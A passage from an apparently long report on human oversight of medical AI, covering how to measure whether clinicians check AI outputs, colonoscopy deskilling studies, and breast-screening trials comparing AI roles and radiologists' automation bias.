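| Overrides | Whether people ever reject the AI's answer | They become rarer both when the AI improves and when people stop checking |
| Time per case | Whether there was time for a proper check | A long time may reflect an interruption or a repair |
| Outcomes after disagreement | Who was right when the person and the AI differed | Errors that both made never appear |

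Override counts and agreement rates don't separate the AI errors people caught from the right answers they rejected. How often people change their own answers is no easier to interpret. The experts in *EduPanel* changed 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, although they agreed with its wrong ratings much less than with its right ones. An expert who leaves a rating alone may have spotted the AI's mistake or may never have considered its answer. It helps to ask people whether they agree with the AI and to record their response separately from their final decision.

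Time per case is more informative. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish the two groups of tasks, so high activity in a log is weak evidence of checking. Self-reported confidence is no better, since people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses.

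Outcomes are the most valuable record, but they take the longest to arrive. The decision can also affect whether anyone learns the outcome. If an AI diagnoses a clot, the doctor overrules it and sends the patient home, and the clot dissolves, nobody learns that the AI was right. To find errors that the person and the AI both made, the organisation should take a random sample of cases where they agreed and have another person judge them without seeing either answer.

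### Unaided tests and loss of skill

These logs don't show how well people would work without the AI. People may have to do so when it fails, and they may need the same skill to catch its errors. The best-known evidence that routine AI use could weaken this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI to mark possible polyps. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others.

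The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
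| Without AI, before introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The table also shows why an organisation needs a baseline from before introduction. The AI seems to add 3 points when compared with unaided work in the same months, but detection with AI was 3 points lower than in the earlier period. That drop could be due to chance.

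The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether patients in the second period were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. Centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

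A prospective Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their rates before and after the AI period was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

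The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall to about 23%. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing their skill. After only three months, that also seems more likely than a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, finds the results of a three-year study reassuring. Unaided detection did not decline in that study, but the doctors also gained three years of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

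In a letter with the same title as that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. The letter's advice is sensible even if the fall turns out to have another cause, because an organisation that never switches the AI off can't tell whether its staff still manage without it.

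Unaided tests need large numbers too. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. For one doctor with 100 unaided examinations, the margin of error is about 9 points, so a single bad quarter is weak evidence about that doctor's skill. Hospitals could pool their results to reach the numbers needed. Staff who read stored images can instead judge a set with known answers once or twice a year, with new images each time so that they can't remember the answers.

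## Medical image reading: what each AI role does to cancer detection and workload

Breast screening programmes examine enough women to compare AI roles precisely, which a single hospital can rarely do. They also examine women in the same way and often learn later which cancers they missed. Several large studies have found that AI can save radiologists a great deal of work reading mammograms (breast X-rays) without lowering the number of cancers they find. It is much less clear which AI role helps radiologists find the most cancers, because most of the studies compared one role with ordinary reading rather than with another role.

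### How double reading works

In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If both consider it normal, the woman gets a negative result. In Sweden, if either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for more imaging and possibly a biopsy. British programmes send disagreements to arbitration, in which another reader or a panel decides.

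A breast screening programme can err by recalling a healthy woman, which worries her and uses up appointments, or by missing a cancer. Some missed cancers are found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, since some were invisible on the mammogram or had not yet developed.

Screening typically finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so double reading takes about 400 readings for each cancer found. The shortage of breast radiologists in many countries is a large part of the case for AI.

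### One mammogram under each role

Suppose a mammogram shows a small tumour that is easy to overlook. What happens next depends on the AI's score and on its role.

| Role | If the AI gives a high score | If the AI gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reader | Radiologists see a mark on the tumour while they read | Radiologists see no mark but still read the image |
| Second reader | A radiologist who missed the tumour then sees the mark and can change the answer | The radiologist's first answer stands |
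| Independent reader | The case goes to consensus or arbitration even if the one radiologist missed the tumour | Only one radiologist has a chance to find the tumour |
| Triage that removes cases | Radiologists read the image as usual | No radiologist sees the image |
| Triage that allocates readers | Two radiologists read the image | One radiologist reads the image |
| Triage that recalls automatically | The programme recalls the woman before any radiologist has read the image | Radiologists read the image as usual |

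A programme can combine these forms of triage. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes decision referral, in which radiologists read only the cases that the AI classifies with low confidence.

The term "second reader" is confusing because many papers on breast screening use it for an AI that replaces the second radiologist. In this report, such an AI is an independent reader, because its reading counts as a vote and it doesn't show marks to a radiologist who has just finished reading.

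An AI can also review a whole team's decision, working as an additional reader that checks mammograms people have already cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, two or three senior readers looked again at the regions it had marked.

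### How regulators classify these uses

The US regulator, the FDA, classifies most image-reading software by what it puts out:

| FDA category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks places that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Characterises a lesion, for example by how suspicious it looks |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds lesions and characterises them |
| Triage and notification (CADt) | Alerts clinicians to urgent images so that they read them sooner |

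All four are class II, the FDA's middle risk level. A product's instructions, not its category, determine whether radiologists see its marks during or after their own reading.

The FDA defines triage more narrowly than screening researchers do. Triage software may change the order in which people read images, but it may not remove an image from the queue. An AI that cleared mammograms by itself would therefore need a different kind of authorisation. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system that decides alone, belongs to a separate category for retinal diagnosis. None of the four categories describes an AI that replaces one of two human readers. That role is relevant mainly in Europe, because US programmes typically use one reader.

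European Union law classifies medical software by how much harm a wrong output could do, and requires a CE mark before sale. In 2022, Oxipit obtained one for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. European certification can therefore cover software that removes cases from radiologists' workload, at least for chest X-rays. Each screening programme still has to decide whether to adopt a certified product.

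### Earlier comparisons of second and concurrent reading

The FDA approved the first software for marking mammograms in 1998, as a second reader. Researchers then asked whether radiologists could save time by seeing the marks from the start, with the software as a concurrent reader. In 2007 Florian Beyer and colleagues tested this with four radiologists who looked for nodules in 50 chest CT scans. The radiologists found more nodules with the software as a second reader but worked faster with it as a concurrent reader.

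A year later, Stuart Taylor and colleagues reported a similar trade-off for CT colonography, a scan of the bowel. Radiologists took less time with concurrent reading and found about as many polyps of 6 mm or more, but they found more of the smaller polyps with second reading. In second reading, the radiologist completes a search before seeing any marks, which probably explains both the extra findings and the extra time.

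Mammography software did less well outside such experiments. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* summarises a 2008 trial by Gilbert and colleagues, which compared one reader using the software with two readers without it on mammograms from the same 28,204 women. The single reader found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the two readers found 7.06, but the single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues examined over 600,000 US mammograms and found that radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 whether or not they used the software.

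Today's systems learn from very large image collections and are more accurate, so the older results are a poor guide to how many cancers today's systems would find. The trade-off between time and thoroughness may still apply, but none of the large breast-screening studies below compared second and concurrent reading directly.

### Results by role in 13 studies

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings. The ratios in the table compare screening with and without AI, so 1.00 means no difference. Brackets give 95% intervals.

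| Role | Studies | Cancers found | Recalls | First readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | Down 44% to 70% |
| Independent reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Usually halved |
| Concurrent reader | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | Unchanged |
| All | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) | – |

Triage looks best, with 11% fewer recalls and far less reading, although the range of 44% to 70% leaves out a US simulation in which the AI removed only 19% of mammograms. Four of the five triage studies were simulations that applied a rule to old mammograms. Researchers can count the cancers in the mammograms a rule would have removed, but they have trouble counting any extra cancers triage would have detected, because most of the women whom radiologists had cleared had no further tests.

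The simulations' design also explains much of the result. The researchers set their thresholds to keep cancer detection at its previous level, so a ratio near 1 was unsurprising. If the AI removes a healthy woman's mammogram, no radiologist can recall her by mistake, so recalls tend to fall. In the one randomised trial in the group, Sweden's MASAI, the AI removed no mammograms and the recall rate did not fall (2.15% with AI, 2.04% without).

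When AI served as an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a slight fall to a 90% rise. The 90% rise comes from a German simulation that counted a woman as recalled if either the radiologist or the AI flagged her, with no consensus meeting to dismiss false alarms. The rule for settling disagreements therefore affects recalls at least as much as the AI does.

Disagreements also take up radiologists' time. In an Australian simulation, replacing one reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 305%, and the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose by 15 percentage points. Sossavi and colleagues' figures suggest that the change would still save time, although they warn that it may simply move the work to arbitration. For every 10,000 women, the programme would save 10,000 readings and add 1,500 arbitrations, so it would lose time only if each arbitration took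 more than about six and a half times as long as a reading. With a stricter threshold, the share going to arbitration rose by 5 points.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found in a simulation that replacing the second reader with Google's AI would have cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. This supports the idea that arbitration uses up only part of the time saved.

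The evidence on concurrent readers is limited. Both studies compared women screened with AI to women screened earlier without it, so other changes could have affected the results. The pooled ratio suggests no increase in recalls, but the larger study, from Córdoba in Spain, found one. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that detection there rose by 3.2 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls by 7 per 1,000.

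The table cannot show which role is best because the studies used different AI systems, thresholds and populations. The triage studies were also designed to save work, while the concurrent-reader studies were designed to find more cancers.

### Replacing a reader only when the AI agrees

One way to avoid extra arbitration is to keep the second radiologist for disagreements. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) simulated this in the ARIES study, using 306,839 past cases from three British screening centres. In one version, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. In the other, it replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader agreed that no recall was needed. In both versions, a second person read all other cases, as in ordinary double reading. The first version is close to a hybrid confirmation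 tree, with the second radiologist as tiebreaker.

| | Two people | AI replaces the second reader on any agreement | AI replaces the second reader only on "no recall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Recall rate | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Human reading workload | 100% | 57.5% | 60.4% |

Requiring a second person to confirm every recall reduced the workload saving by only about 3 percentage points. Cancer detection stayed within the study's limit of a 5% relative loss at every centre and in every age, breast density and ethnic group, though only one centre recorded ethnicity.

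ARIES was a simulation, so it could not show whether the AI would have helped radiologists find more cancers. The AI flagged 41.2% of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer, but those flags would have helped only if radiologists had acted on them. Several of the researchers worked for the AI's maker.

### Four arrangements for the same women

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD avoided the problem of comparing different populations by having two radiologists and an AI read the same 55,581 women's mammograms at a Stockholm hospital, each without seeing the others' answers (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists could see the AI's score and marks. The researchers could work out what each combination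 of readers would have found by leaving out the cases that only readers outside that combination had flagged.

| Per 10,000 women | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Two radiologists and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readings by radiologists | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Cases sent to consensus | 738 | 895 | 1,080 | 569 |
| Recalls | 293 | 280 | 309 | 155 |
| Cancers found | 45 | 47 | 48 | 44 |

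Replacing one radiologist with the AI found slightly more cancers with slightly fewer recalls. It saved 10,000 readings but sent 157 more cases to consensus. Even if each of the two radiologists at a meeting spent five times as long on a case as on a reading, the programme would still save the equivalent of about 8,400 readings. (Sossavi's table lists a 21% fall in consensus cases for this arrangement, but the trial reported a 21% rise.)

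"AI alone" means the AI was the only first reader, but two radiologists still decided whom to recall. This setup found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and nearly halved recalls. About 29% of the women it would have recalled had cancer, compared with 15% under ordinary double reading.

One radiologist working with the AI found 15 more cancers in the whole trial than the AI alone, but this led to 695 more recalls and required one extra reading for each of the 55,581 women. That is about 46 recalls and 3,700 readings for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a needless recall, and on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

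The low recall figure for AI alone may not carry over to practice. At the consensus meetings, radiologists knew when two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. If AI were the only initial reader, a consensus meeting might recall more women and perhaps find more cancers. The trial also can't compare interval cancers between the arrangements, because all three readers assessed every woman.

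Two radiologists and AI together found 19 more cancers than two radiologists alone, with 87 more recalls and 46% more consensus cases. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) reports a broadly similar result from using AI as an additional reader in live screening, with 24 more cancers and 70 more recalls after people reviewed the cases that the AI flagged. These arrangements add only three to five recalls per extra cancer found, but they increase radiologists' work.

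### MASAI and the number of missed cancers

MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden, provides the best evidence on missed cancers. It assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The same pool of 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

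In the AI group, a risk score from 1 to 10 determined what happened to each mammogram:

| AI risk score | Number of radiologists | AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Available after the radiologist's own reading |
| 10 | Two | Available after each radiologist's own reading |

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They were supposed to turn on the marks only at the end of a reading, so the marks worked as a second reader, although papers often describe them as concurrent support.

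*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines these with the earlier figures.

| Per 10,000 women | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 11,500 | 20,700 |
| Recalls | 209 | 194 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 146 | 145 |
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| Interval cancers | 15.5 | 17.6 |

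Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the comparison group, with almost no extra false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the lower number of interval cancers (82 compared with 93) as a benefit of AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did meet its aim of showing that any increase was probably smaller than its limit of 20%. This is reassuring for a programme that wants to save radiologists' time, but it doesn't prove that AI prevents missed cancers.

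Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, that gives

338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%.

Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm also raises this percentage, so higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that patients are better off. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, so earlier diagnosis is plausible. Comparing the two groups' later screenings would help settle the question.

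MASAI can't show whether triage or detection support helped radiologists find the extra cancers. The AI group differed from the control group in four ways: most women had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw a risk score, they could turn on marks, and they had instructions about the highest scores. Having fewer readers does not by itself help anyone see a tumour, so the extra detections probably came from the score, the marks or the instructions. A four-group trial could separate the effects of the two roles by comparing ordinary double reading, triage alone, marks alone and both together.

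### PRAIM and its safety-net alert

Germany's PRAIM study tested an alert that appears only after a radiologist has called a mammogram normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The AI, a CE-certified product from Vara, tagged low-risk mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious without initially alerting the radiologist. If the radiologist called one of these suspicious mammograms normal, a "safety net" alert showed where to look and prompted the radiologist to decide again.

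The safety net puts the AI in the reviewer role. Here is what happened among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---|
| AI found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared because a radiologist had called it normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About 9% of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, a high rate given that screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist, who read the images separately, might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

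Overall, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These figures depend on a large statistical adjustment because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers adjusted for the pair of readers and the AI's tag, and several other methods gave similar results, but no adjustment can rule out every difference between the groups.

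More than half of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Unnecessary treatment is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms the AI tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. Sossavi and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that AI marks can speed up reading, but the mammograms tagged "normal" were also easier to read. PRAIM did not measure reading times without AI.

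Radiologists read every woman's mammograms in PRAIM, but the researchers also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged ones, which made up 56.7% of the total. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists had found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, or one in about 7,700. Without a human reading, those 20 would have been missed, in addition to any cancers that the radiologists missed too.

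### Adoption and larger trials

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast cancer screening, according to Lund University, but the evidence that it increases cancer detection is still narrow. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, notes that only one randomised trial has shown an increase, in one country and with one AI system. The review found good support for using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

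A programme also can't assume that another programme's threshold will suit its own images. When 12 British sites ran Google's AI in the background on 9,266 cases, its scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. In ScreenTrustCAD, researchers used older images to set a threshold meant to raise detection by 2%, but the actual increase was larger.

England began a much bigger trial on 23 November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The physician Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, writes that it will run at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace the second human reader. If the trial does test this, it will provide far more evidence on AI as an independent reader. So far, that evidence has come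 mostly from simulations.

Triage can also decide who gets another test after a normal mammogram. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI selected women who had a negative mammogram but seemed to be at high risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that, among these women, those who had an extra MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. The comparison shows that MRI helped the women the AI selected, but not that the AI selected them better than another method, such as measuring breast density, would have.

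## Medical image reading: how radiologists respond to each AI role

A screening programme can find more cancers with AI even if its radiologists accept some of the AI's errors and dismiss some of its correct marks. Suppose that radiologists working alone would find 75 of 100 cancers. The AI marks 15 of the 25 they would miss, and they act on ten of those marks and dismiss five. It also leaves some of the other 75 cancers unmarked, and the radiologists overlook four of these because they trust the unmarked image. The programme now finds 81 cancers and reports a gain of six, which doesn't show the five correct marks that the radiologists dismissed or the four cancers that they would have found without AI. If they trusted the AI more, they would dismiss fewer correct marks but overlook more unmarked cancers, so a programme needs to know how its radiologists respond to the AI.

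### When a second reader checks the AI's marks

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas first. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 cases with those marks on the screen. They could keep, dismiss or add marks, and their decision was final. The researchers randomised whether the AI or a radiologist went first and, separately, whether the second reader knew which it was.

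| Stage | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 74.0% | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| First radiologist alone (average) | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Final decision, AI first | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Final decision, radiologist first | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting it raised far more false alarms than they did. Second readers removed many of these but not enough to make up the difference, so final accuracy was lower when the AI went first. (The paper's abstract gives the final figures as though they were the AI's own.)

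After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, second readers had about twice the odds of a correct final decision when the first reader was the AI rather than a radiologist (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms. Second readers may have had a healthy suspicion of the AI, but its false alarms may also have been easier to recognise than a radiologist's. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The analysis did not adjust for how obvious the first reader's mistakes were.

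Second readers corrected the first reader in 13.6% of readings when they didn't know who had read first and 19.1% when they did (*p* = 0.029). These are shares of all readings, not of errors, and they combine AI and human first readers. The result supports telling second readers whether an AI or a human read first, but it doesn't show that the word "AI" made them more careful. All the second readers had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical failures, which a label alone would not give them.

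For AI and radiologist first readers combined, the second readers reversed 48% of wrong readings and 5% of right ones. In 13 readings, they dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had marked. Distrust of AI is probably not the main reason, because the second reader knew the source in seven of those 13 readings and didn't know it in the other six. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's many false alarms may have overloaded the readers.

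The experiment is better evidence of how the arrangements differ than of error rates in practice, because cancer was far more common than in real screening and readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

### When the AI's answer is wrong

Radiologists resisted AI errors much less in an earlier experiment. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

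The researchers had invented the suggestions, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so some of the wrong ratings might have occurred anyway. Experience also seems to offer some protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as clear without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times.

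When a real AI missed cancers, experienced readers found far fewer of them with the AI than alone. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader found about ten of them alone and five or six with the AI. Readers accepted about 61% of the AI's misses, but this figure overstates overreliance because they missed about 29% of the same cancers without the AI.

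On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One explanation is that the AI displayed every mark scoring at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram whose three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled this woman without AI, but only two did so with it. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so some of the changes could also come from reading the cases again.

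Eye tracking suggests how a missing mark could do harm. On cancers that the AI missed, Taib's readers made slightly fewer fixations, or pauses of the eye, per second (0.44 compared with 0.47). The difference is too small to explain all of the lost sensitivity, and readers may also have seen a tumour but judged it harmless. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 experiment by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, found that 12 radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it. With AI, they also looked at the tumours for longer and were better at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases. A narrower search therefore helps radiologists when the AI marks the right place, but makes them less likely to find something elsewhere.

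Letting radiologists ask for the AI's marks did not solve the problem. In an experiment described in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), nine radiologists read 150 mammograms without AI, with marks visible from the start, and with marks available at the click of a button. The experiment measured performance as the chance that a radiologist rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

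| AI result | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Wrong | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Even without AI, radiologists did worse than guessing on the cases that the AI got wrong, because many of those cases misled people too. Delaying the AI's marks made no difference, possibly because the overall suspicion category was always visible. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), goes further and advises trainees to form their own reading before opening any AI output. Gommers did not test this, and judging first has had mixed results elsewhere, including among veterinary radiologists.

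Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from differences in the kind of error the AI made. People can check a wrong prompt, but when a prompt is missing they get no cue to look for a problem, as in Skitka's flight task. The radiologists in Strasbourg also knew the AI's weaknesses and saw many false alarms, whereas Dratsch's participants began with ten correct suggestions. Those correct suggestions probably encouraged them to trust the AI, although neither experiment varied how accurate the AI was at the start.

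### How arbitrators treat the AI's findings

When the AI is an independent reader, its flag has an effect only if the people who settle disagreements accept it. Dembrower and colleagues examined these decisions in ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, consensus meetings recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Yet doctors found cancer in 22% of the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

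Every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist therefore led to about five detected cancers, and every 1,000 from the AI led to about ten, even though a much smaller share of the AI's flags led to a recall. The meetings evidently gave the AI's flags too little weight relative to a radiologist's. They may still have been right to dismiss most of them, because the 22% describes only the AI flags that looked convincing enough for a recall. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, the Hungarian study of AI as an additional reader, shows a similar pattern. People recalled only about 3% of the women whom the AI flagged for review, but about a third of those recalled had cancer.

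Long follow-up can show which dismissals were mistakes. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two human readers with one reader and Google's AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers, 22 people in all, arbitrated the cases that each arrangement would have sent to them. The researchers then checked which women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The published percentages imply these numbers:

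| When doctors found the cancer | Two people: flagged → recalled | Person and AI: flagged → recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Between screenings (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next screening (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |

Before arbitration, the person and AI together flagged 124 of the cancers that doctors found later, while two people flagged 51. After arbitration, these counts fell to 31 and 21. The pairing with AI recalled about 3% more cancers in total, a difference that could be due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion simulation of the same AI, had predicted a 17.7% gain in detection. Most of the predicted benefit therefore depends on what arbitrators decide.

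The radiologists overruled the AI's recall for 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without, sparing about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed. Of the 93 cancers, 28 were found between screenings (interval cancers) and 52 at the next screening. Recalling all 93 women would not necessarily have led to earlier diagnoses, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 whose cancer had a recorded location. The clearest missed opportunities were the 24 women in whom the AI had marked only the cancer.

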